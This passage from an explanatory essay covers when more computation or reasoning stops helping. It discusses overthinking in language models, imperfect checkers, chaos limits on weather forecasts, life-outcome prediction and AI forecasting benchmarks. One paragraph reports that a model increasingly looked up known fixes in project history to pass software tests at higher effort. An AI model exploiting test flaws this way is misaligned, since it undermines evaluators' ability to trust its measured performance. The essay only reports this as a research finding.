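Jiang and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment with 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and two actions. The agent saw between 5 and 50 short runs of random behaviour, estimated the rewards and probabilities from them, and planned with values of γ from 0 up to the true value of 0.99. As γ rose and the planning horizon lengthened, losses first fell and then rose. The best γ increased with the amount of data, but even with 50 runs it averaged well below 0.99. Choosing γ by cross-validation did nearly as well as using the best fixed γ for each amount of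 data.

These random problems probably favour short horizons, because each action can lead to half of all the states, so the later effects of different actions soon become similar. A short horizon would make studying medicine look like a terrible choice, because the rewards come only after years of study and expense.

A related test used UCT, a program that plans by simulating possible futures, on a task in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. This time the model of the world was accurate, but the program could run only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations for each decision. At each of these limits, the program earned the most when it looked a medium number of steps ahead, and the best number of steps increased with the number of simulations. More computation helped, but not if the program used it all to look further ahead.

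### Deeper search in games

Chess programs have traditionally looked a set number of moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a rough formula, and worked backwards, assuming that each player picks their best move. This method, called minimax, usually plays better the deeper it searches. But Nau reported in *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) that in infinitely many games, searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random.

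To see how this can happen, consider a small model in which every position offers two moves, and a position is lost if both moves give the opponent a won position. The share of lost positions, *p*, stays the same at every depth if *p* = (1 − *p*)², which gives 38%. The program misjudges a random 10% of the positions where its search stops, whatever their depth.

To recognise a lost position one move earlier, the program has to judge both of the next positions correctly, so its error rate there nearly doubles, to 19%. It does better with won positions, because some have two winning moves and the program needs to spot only one. But 76% of them have a single winning move, and then one mistake about that move is usually enough. Two moves of search therefore multiply small error rates by about 2 × 0.76, or 1.5:

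| Moves searched | Positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 8 | 32% |

By comparison, a program that called every position won would be wrong 38% of the time.

Chess differs from this model in ways that help deeper search. A player who is a queen ahead is usually still a queen ahead after the next move, so won positions cluster together and often have several winning moves. Positions closer to the end of the game are also often easier to judge. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* shows that modeling positions with numerical scores and suitable errors is enough to remove the problem.

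Even in chess, looking further ahead can sometimes lead to worse decisions. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found such situations in two chess endgames and in the board game kalah. Minimax is vulnerable because it treats rough scores as exact. Nau, in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, proposed combining the scores differently, by treating them as probabilities of winning.

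### Longer reasoning in language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning the models do. This reasoning is a form of test-time computation, the computation a trained model uses to answer one question. Researchers usually measure it in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model writes.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks in which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then reads some irrelevant probabilities, and has to say how many fruits it has. With little or no reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, and to about 80% when the distraction was computer code. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and its accuracy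 on the code version rose with a larger reasoning budget.

The largest drop was in DeepSeek's R1. When it answered questions containing five distractions several times each, its shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. But a model may write more because it is already confused, so the long reasoning may not have caused the mistakes. When Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves, R1's accuracy did not drop with more reasoning, while Claude Opus 4's did, so the Claude result is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself did harm.

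Another task, which resembles the tests of simple heuristics, asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate. When the researchers added 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades, the model kept relying mainly on hours of study, and the decline disappeared. Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests.

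A simple calculation shows why longer reasoning can help on some questions and do harm on others. Suppose that each time a model reconsiders its answer, it abandons a right answer with probability *b* and corrects a wrong one with probability *g*. Its accuracy then moves towards *g*/(*g* + *b*) from any starting point. If *b* is 0.02 and *g* is 0.08, this is 80%. After ten rounds, a model that started at 30% accuracy reaches 63%, while one that started at 98% drops to 86%. Under these assumptions, longer reasoning does the most harm on questions the model would have got right immediately, such as counting two fruits.

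The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also concludes that accuracy often rises and then declines as reasoning gets longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which more capable models reached their best accuracy with less reasoning.

But measurements can easily overstate how much accuracy a model loses by continuing to reason. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) interrupted six open models at many points in their reasoning and made them answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after the point of highest accuracy, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 percentage points lower than at that point. The optimizer's curse again explains part of this gap, because the highest point was picked from noisy measurements.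 If a model's true accuracy stayed at 50% throughout, each measurement would have a standard error of 12.5 points, and the best of 30 points would look about 25 points better than the last. The distortion is smaller when true accuracy is close to 0 or 100%.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, found that stopping a group of open models at their first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten points on average, mostly on questions about images. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires knowing the answer. The gain also includes lucky guesses. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, since models abandoned right answers more often on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. Existing early-stopping methods shortened the reasoning but did not prevent these losses.

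### Do the models of 2026 still do this?

The strongest recent models mostly benefit from more reasoning. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests them on large data-analysis jobs of the kind that companies do. These are the average scores at each level of effort:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
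| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | not offered |

Only Gemini 3.8 Flash declined, by less than a point. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, the Claude 5.5 models also improved steeply with more reasoning, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

On some tasks, more reasoning improves accuracy little or not at all. In *FutureSim* (2026), GPT-5.5 predicted world events more accurately as its effort rose to high, but extra-high effort brought no further improvement. More reasoning also can't do much for a model that has missed what is in a picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 questions that require looking closely at images. Moving GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to extra-high effort made it nearly a hundred times as expensive but raised its accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%.

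More reasoning still sometimes lowers accuracy. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests whether models can work out what words such as "here" refer to. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at its highest reasoning setting, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each did worse after one increase in their reasoning setting. In its *Migration guide*, Anthropic warns users of Claude Opus 5 that the maximum setting can lead to overthinking on simpler tasks.

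But a small decline may be chance. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort. At extra-high effort, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. If each of these 13 changes were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen 58% of the time. When Sun and colleagues ran another set of tasks four times, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict.

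Scoring rules can also hide declines. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six leading models keep submitting answers until they had used millions of tokens. They counted each model's best submission, so more computation could not lower its score. Compared with the usual budgets, the extra computation added 11.7 percentage points on 12 very hard mathematics problems and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, but only 0.3 on the medical benchmark HealthBench. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it.

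Longer reasoning still sometimes does harm, but in the strongest models of 2026 the harm is usually small compared with the gains on hard tasks. These benchmarks can't show whether the newest models would still get the apple-and-orange problem wrong, because few ordinary tasks contain such deliberate distractions.

### Many attempts and an imperfect checker

Another way to use test-time computation is to generate many answers and keep one that passes a check, such as a set of tests for a computer program. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies what happens when some wrong programs also pass.

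Suppose each attempt has a chance *r* of being right and a chance *f* of being wrong but passing anyway. If the model keeps trying until something passes, the result is right with probability

*r*/(*r* + *f*).

With *r* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.05 this is 80%, and more attempts will not raise it. A model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt will be more accurate however many attempts the weaker model makes.

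Stroebl and colleagues measured this by having models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used HumanEval's original tests as the checker and a much more thorough set to find out which programs really worked. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the original tests, and several could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

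When a wrong answer does damage, more attempts can make the overall result worse. Suppose a right program earns 1 point and a wrong one that passes loses 4. Of 100 tasks, 80 are easy and 20 are hard. Each attempt has a chance *r* of being right and a chance *f* of being wrong but passing (*r* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.01 on easy tasks, *r* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.04 on hard ones). One attempt at each task earns 42 points in total, and up to four attempts earn 61. But by then the model has solved nearly all the easy tasks, and most of what passes on the hard ones is wrong. Up to ten attempts earn 49, and up to a hundred earn only 14. With the same penalty of 4, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined in this way. They didn't count the cost of computation, so this is another case where more computation does harm even when it is free.

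Newer models should produce fewer wrong programs that pass, but the ceiling applies to any model whose checker makes mistakes. It disappears with a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a program that verifies formal mathematical proofs. McFadyen and colleagues also found that repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 percentage points when models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they did not. Without a checker, a user can still take the most common answer or average several forecasts, but the gains from voting level off quickly.

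More effort can also lead a model to exploit flaws in a test more often. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol on software tasks where the correct fix was sometimes visible in the project's history. The model looked up the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%.

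### When to stop

Even computation that does no harm may not be worth its price. A calculation is valuable only if it might change the decision, and the value of one more step is

expected value of the best choice after the step − value of the best choice now − cost of the step.

For example, a shopkeeper can rent one of two shops. The first is worth 10, and the second is equally likely to be worth 6 or 12. Without an inspection, the first is the better choice, because the second is worth 9 on average. An inspection would reveal the second shop's value. Half the time the shopkeeper would switch and get 12, and otherwise they would stay with the first and get 10, for an average of 11. The inspection is worth paying for if it costs less than 1. If the second shop were worth either 6 or 9, the inspection would be worth nothing, because the shopkeeper would choose the first shop whatever the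 result.

Ignoring the time and computation it uses, an extra step of searching or planning makes choices worse on average only if the decision-maker misinterprets the result, as the charity did when it treated faulty estimates as accurate.

The economic rule is to stop when the expected gain from one more step is less than its cost. Suppose the charity makes only bell-curve errors and each assessment costs it 0.01. Assessing a twentieth programme raises the winner's expected value by slightly more than 0.01, and assessing a twenty-first raises it by slightly less, so the charity should stop at 20. This is the accuracy-effort trade-off, and the reason to stop disappears if assessments become free. But when some estimates have misplaced decimal points, a charity that trusts its estimates should stop at about 40 even if assessments are free. Better estimates or a better checker would remove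 that limit, but faster computers would not.

People who use language models can rarely calculate the expected gain from more reasoning. Sun and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably choose the right level of effort from a description of the task either. They tested a simple method that starts with the lowest effort and raises it only when a check shows the answer is wrong. This did at least as well as always using the highest effort, for every model and benchmark, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. On tasks a model could solve at every level, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The method needs a reliable check, and part of its success comes from having several attempts when the highest setting had only one.

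## Limits set by chance, chaos and missing data

More reasoning can't help much when the available information doesn't determine the answer. Suppose a stall sells 100 ice creams on dry days and 20 on wet days, and half of all days are wet. An owner who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather can minimize the average squared error by predicting sales of 60. That prediction is always off by 40, so the squared error is 1,600. With a weather forecast that is right 90% of the time, the owner should predict 92 after a dry forecast and 28 after a wet one. The average squared error then falls to 576, and with a perfect forecast it would fall to zero.

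Each of these numbers is the irreducible error for someone with that information. In general, if *x* stands for everything the predictor knows,

irreducible error = average of the variance of *y* among cases with the same *x*.

The limit is the same for the stall's owner and a supercomputer if both have the same data, but it can fall when new data arrive. A cleverer owner with no forecast still cannot get below 1,600, but is more likely to think of looking for one.

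### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known attempt to measure how predictable people's lives are. The attempt was a contest that used data from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. Entrants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also received outcomes for half of the families when the child was 15, and had to predict the same outcomes for other families.

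The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, eviction, whether the child's main carer lost a job, and whether that carer took part in job training. The organisers scored the 160 teams by *R*², which is 0 for predicting the average every time and 1 for perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four. At an *R*² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it is when predicting the average.

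The organisers also ran a benchmark regression with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome, or a closely related measure, at age nine. The benchmark did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others.

But the contest doesn't show that the teams had reached the irreducible error. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides prediction error into irreducible error and learning error, the sum of the squared bias and variance from earlier sections. Learning error could easily have been large here. If the best linear formula explained a fifth of the variation in grades, the earlier rule of thumb implies that plain regression on all 12,942 variables would need about 65,000 families to beat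 predicting the average grade for every child, and the teams had only 2,121. Better methods need fewer families, but nobody knows how close the winners came to the best possible formula.

### What the survey missed

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out where the errors came from. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far from the most accurate entry's prediction.

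Some of the causes arose after the survey data ended, when the children were nine, so the data could not have included them. A boy called Charles (the names are pseudonyms) attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. During the term for which the model predicted his grades, he was in the basement, where he often played video games instead of working. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his was 1.75. A girl called Bella began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly.

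Other causes existed by then, but the researchers hadn't measured them well. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because a neighbour got her ready for school and her grandparents helped her get into a better school. Hennessey, who did much worse than predicted, had said in the survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother. That was the lowest of four possible answers, so she was grouped with children who had much milder problems. In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

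Lundberg and colleagues explain in an earlier draft, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), that adding families reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding questions can reduce irreducible error, but it may increase learning error because there is more to estimate from the same number of families. The interviews did not reveal a short list of missing questions that would have fixed the predictions. Lola's neighbour mattered to her, but asking about neighbours might not have helped the researchers predict outcomes for most other children.

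### More outcomes, more people and better questions

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the organisers had happened to choose six hard outcomes. It predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03. The complex procedure typically improved on a one-variable regression by only 0.01, and it did worse for 31% of outcomes.

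A few outcomes were much more predictable, including household income (0.53) and the child's height (0.62). For height, a simple regression matched the complex models when Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height relative to others at age nine. The complex models had looked successful because the regression reached only 0.33 when it used the child's sex alone.

Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine-learning methods, and they say it is still an open question how newer ones such as TabPFN would do. Another approach is to use what a language model has learned from other text to try to make up for the small sample. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) turned survey records into written life histories and fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter language model on them.

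*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest in which teams tried a similar approach with far more data. In 2024, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some entries learned from government records on about four million people. Others used a detailed survey whose training data included outcomes for only 987 people.

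The organisers used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted, and has a maximum of 1. On the government records, a standard method based on decision trees scored 0.59, and a language model and a network trained on sequences of life events each scored 0.57. The best entry on the survey data scored 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier to reach, but the survey model also had a smaller squared error than the government-records model when the organisers tested both on the same people.

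The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A regression on those answers alone scored 0.64. Tax, work and housing records for four million people could not replace that question, and adding people beyond about 100,000 hardly helped. Combining the sources helped a little. When the organisers gave the survey model the predictions from the government records, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people in both datasets.

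Better methods can also make new kinds of data usable. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports that models could predict these outcomes from essays by Britons born in 1958. A researcher limited to regression couldn't use the essays, because a regression can't take raw text as input.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In the surveys, the missing information was about people. In a chaotic system, the missing information can be a tiny error in measuring the starting point. The error grows exponentially, so that an initial error *e*₀ becomes *e*₀ × exp(*λt*) after time *t*, where *λ* is the growth rate. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, *E*. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives the forecast horizon:

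*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*E*/*e*₀).

If errors double every two days, *λ* is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. The horizon then depends on the quality of the measurements as follows:

| Initial error, as a share of the tolerated error | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 6.6 days |
| 1/100 | 13.3 days |
| 1/1,000 | 19.9 days |
| 1/1,000,000 | 39.9 days |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the forecast horizon by 6.6 days. The formula sets no upper limit on the horizon, but the tenth extra week is vastly harder to gain than the first. Once the calculations are accurate, a faster computer doesn't extend the horizon, because computation doesn't reduce *e*₀. A cleverer forecaster might invent a better instrument, but making measurements ten times more accurate would still add only 6.6 days.

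In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used pinball to argue that chaos would limit even a superintelligent predictor. When a ball hits a round pin slightly to one side of the expected spot, it leaves at a different angle and moves further from its predicted path until it hits the next pin. If each bounce makes the error five times as large, a tenth of a millimetre of error in the ball's measured position grows to a centimetre after about three bounces. Measuring the position to the width of an atom, a million times more precisely, extends this to about 12 bounces. Quantum mechanics limits any further gain from better measurements.

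### What AI weather models gained

Weather is the most thoroughly studied case. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the accepted forecasting limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model doubled every five days. Most later estimates are slightly longer. One put the limit for the mid-latitudes at about 15 days, assuming measurement errors one-tenth of today's.

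The formula assumes that errors grow at a constant rate, but in the atmosphere, errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in the position of a large storm, and then spread to larger scales. Each tenfold improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first added 6.6 days and each later one added half as much as the last, the total gain could never exceed about 13 days. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, and it would limit how far ahead the weather can be forecast however good the instruments were.

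*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models beat the best physics-based models on many common measures and need far less computing power to make a forecast. Developers train them on about 40 years of past weather, though an earlier estimate put the records needed to forecast from past data at about 10³⁰ years. That estimate applied only to forecasting by searching for past days that closely resembled today. Neural networks can learn from days that are only partly alike, and from similar weather in other places.

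Part of the success comes from modeling the weather in less detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, that forecast in time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0. Some of this difference may arise because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error. But the researchers found the same effect in a small artificial atmosphere, where a model trained on every variable at the finest time steps predicted the large-scale pattern about seven times worse than a model trained only on the large, slow variables at longer steps.

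Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that a model trained on coarse data learns how small features affect large ones on average, without picking up the small features' fast-growing errors. This resembles the way the take-the-best heuristic ignores how cues depend on one another. The drawback is that these models lack the real butterfly effect and poorly predict extreme weather unlike anything in the records.

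### A month of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim produced useful forecasts well beyond two weeks, but only for weather that had already happened. They ran GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, from a starting point in 2020, compared the forecast with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting point slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each forecast. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, so the improved starting points were plausible.

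Vonich and Hakim fitted the initial conditions of weather forecasts to the weather of the following 14 days. Across 732 starting times, this cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average. For 61 of those starting times, they fitted the initial conditions to the following 32 days. These forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and showed some detectable skill for 33 days.

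But the data used for fitting included nearly all of those 33 days, so this isn't an out-of-sample test. The 14-day fits are more convincing because they used no weather data after day 14, yet their errors stayed below those of ordinary forecasts until about day 30. However, a forecast can be better than an ordinary one at day 25 and still not be good.

The adjustments may have corrected faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting points to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, so the real improvement in the measurements may be larger than 21%. Nobody can use this method to forecast next month's weather, because it requires that weather as an input. The results give reason to doubt that two weeks is a firm limit, but they don't show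 whether anyone can find such starting points in time to make a forecast.

### Acting instead of predicting

Some people argue that limits on prediction also limit intelligence. An early draft of Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who holds that beyond some horizon "further computational power doesn't help you". Lawrence concludes that this places a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions too.

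Sotala accepts that the limits exist but replies that humans may be far from them. Sotala's evidence comes from forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues. The best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. If ordinary forecasters had been at the limit, nobody could have beaten them using the same public information.

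Lawrence's step from prediction to decisions is also open to doubt, because people often succeed without predicting far ahead. Charles's mother didn't foresee that he would play games in the basement, but when she noticed the problem, she told him "no more downstairs", and his grades recovered. Lundberg and colleagues argue in their 2023 draft that accurate prediction is often only a means to an end, and that decision makers should care whether their decisions turn out better.

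Frequent correction is especially effective when deviations grow exponentially. Suppose someone wants to keep a system on a planned path for 30 days, and any deviation doubles every two days. Without correction, a small deviation becomes 32,768 times as large. If they measure the deviation and push the system back every day, whatever remains grows only about 1.4-fold before the next correction, so they need to predict only one day ahead. Pinball players do something similar when they trap the ball on a raised flipper, which removes the effect of earlier bounces and lets them aim.

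People can also choose plans that work whatever happens. Suppose dry and wet summers are equally likely. A farmer's wheat earns 10 in a dry summer and 2 in a wet one, while barley earns 7 in either. Without a forecast, barley is the better choice, because wheat averages only 6. With a perfect forecast, the farmer could plant the better crop each year and earn 8.5 on average. But if the farmer drains the field so that wheat earns 9 in a wet summer, wheat averages 9.5 and always earns more than barley, so the forecast is worth nothing. If drainage costs less than 1 a year, the farmer earns more from it than from a free, perfect forecast.

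These methods have limits. People can't steer a hurricane, although they can evacuate a city. Correction comes too late when the first mistake is irreversible, and it is harder when an opponent is reacting. Even then, skill can matter a great deal. A poker player who can't predict the next card can still win most of the money over a year. Sotala's draft quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who give poker and warfare as examples of uncertain situations where the best moves still reliably improve the chance of success.

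A limit on prediction doesn't imply an equally tight limit on what an intelligent agent can achieve. The difference depends on how much the agent can measure and change, and measuring and changing things often takes money, equipment or other people's consent as well as intelligence.

### Knowing when a forecast can't improve

A failed prediction shows only that the methods people tried didn't work. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers of the Fragile Families contest, said afterwards that either luck plays a major part in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). She thought it was too early to know which.

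Kahneman and Klein wrote that forecasting long-term political events was "simply impossible", because Tetlock's earlier research had found that experts did no better than people who read newspapers. But this result might only mean that the experts had learned little of use. Superforecasters later did much better than other people, though mostly on questions about the next year or so. The claim about the long term therefore remains untested.

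Agreement between methods isn't strong evidence that they have reached the limit of what can be predicted. In the Fragile Families contest, even the two most different entries for each outcome were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, and combining entries hardly helped. The teams may all have reached the limit, or they may all have missed the same patterns in the same 2,121 families.

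In principle, researchers could measure irreducible error by comparing cases that look identical. With two yes-or-no questions, 2,121 families fall into only four groups, and the spread of grades within each group shows how much error those two answers leave. With 12,942 questions, no two families are likely to give the same answers to all of them, so researchers would probably have no matching families to compare. The limit therefore becomes very hard to measure as the information gets richer. This is a problem for anyone who expects a nearby ceiling on geopolitical forecasting, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do, or on intelligence itself, as Chollet does.

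Sivak and colleagues used medical research to simulate a population in which whether someone had a child depended only on age, having a partner, wanting a child and luck. Luck determined how long conception took, whether a pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. A model given everyone's age, partnership status and desire for a child still couldn't perfectly predict who had one. Its F1 score for the survey group was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception.

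The best real entry scored 0.76, so chance in conception and pregnancy alone can't explain why it fell short. Other kinds of luck, such as a couple separating or someone losing a job, may explain some of the remaining gap. The ceiling could also rise if doctors learned to predict some of what the simulation treats as chance, though Sivak and colleagues doubt that anyone will have the necessary data, such as measurements of what happens inside individual cells.

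## AI forecasters compared with skilled people and market prices

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that skilled people are probably already close to the irreducible error in predicting geopolitical events such as elections. They therefore expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams that use simple software. AI might fall short for some other reason, so the prediction could come true even if people are far from the irreducible error. But if AI forecasters clearly beat the best human teams using the same public information, people can't have been close to it.

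### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing forecasting test called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions. Half are market questions, taken from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, which combine users' bets or forecasts into a single probability. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The other half are dataset questions, such as whether a company's share price will be higher in a month than today. A program writes these from templates and public data.

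The institute converts the Brier score *B* into a Brier Index, on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √*B*).

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50.

Forecasters answer different questions, so the institute also adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.083 on 57 market questions, and the price had a score of 0.100 on the same questions, so their adjusted score is −0.017. An AI system with a score of 0.060 on questions where the price had a score of 0.050 would have an adjusted score of +0.010. It would rank below the superforecasters despite its better raw score, because its questions were easier. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

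In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named four AI entries whose overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best came from Cassi AI, a company whose system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news, and combines forecasts from several models.

The institute tested each entry against the assumption that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. So the institute found no clear difference in accuracy, but it didn't show that the entries and the superforecasters were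 equally accurate.

Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, AI had matched the superforecasters in May, and by July, 17 AI entries were ahead of them in a preliminary ranking. The institute thinks AI may have an advantage on these questions because they mostly involve looking up numbers and base rates. It also warned that the results fit parity better than AI superiority, and that its comparison with people depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

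Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, criticized that extrapolation in *Not So Fast* (2026). The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Today's models are answering different questions, so their scores can be compared with the human ones only through the difficulty adjustment. If the questions were the same, the age of the human scores would matter little, since people have probably not become much better or worse at forecasting in two years.

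The lack of teamwork matters more for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was mainly about teams. Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams did better than individuals. Taking the median of many separate forecasts provides some of the advantages of a group, but not the benefit of discussion.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. On 19 November, Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) still cited the July result as evidence that AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

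### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

FutureEval, a contest run by Metaculus, compares AI bots with people on the same questions at nearly the same time, so the comparison doesn't require extrapolating from 2024. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had picked for their track records, answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. Metaculus ranked the bots on a separate set of questions and put the top ten in a team. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

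The bot team's score on each such question is

100 × ln(*p*_bots / *p*_pros),

where the two *p*s are the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 70% and the bots 63%, the bots score −10.5. These are the averages since the contest began, from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the earlier *FutureEval Spring Results*:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
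|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is calculated from the published p-value of 0.935. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the difference was 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from chance.

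Better models and the software that bot makers build around them probably each explain part of the improvement. Metaculus runs its own basic bots, which search for news once and then answer a short prompt several times. The best of these came second out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, by which time more elaborate research methods had started to produce better results.

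Individual professionals still outperform individual bots. In a combined ranking, they took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. The bots had a small advantage in timing. The professionals had three days for each question, while the bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could use news that had just come out.

In contests that anyone can enter, the bots have done even better. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which was still running. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the leading bots.

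### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

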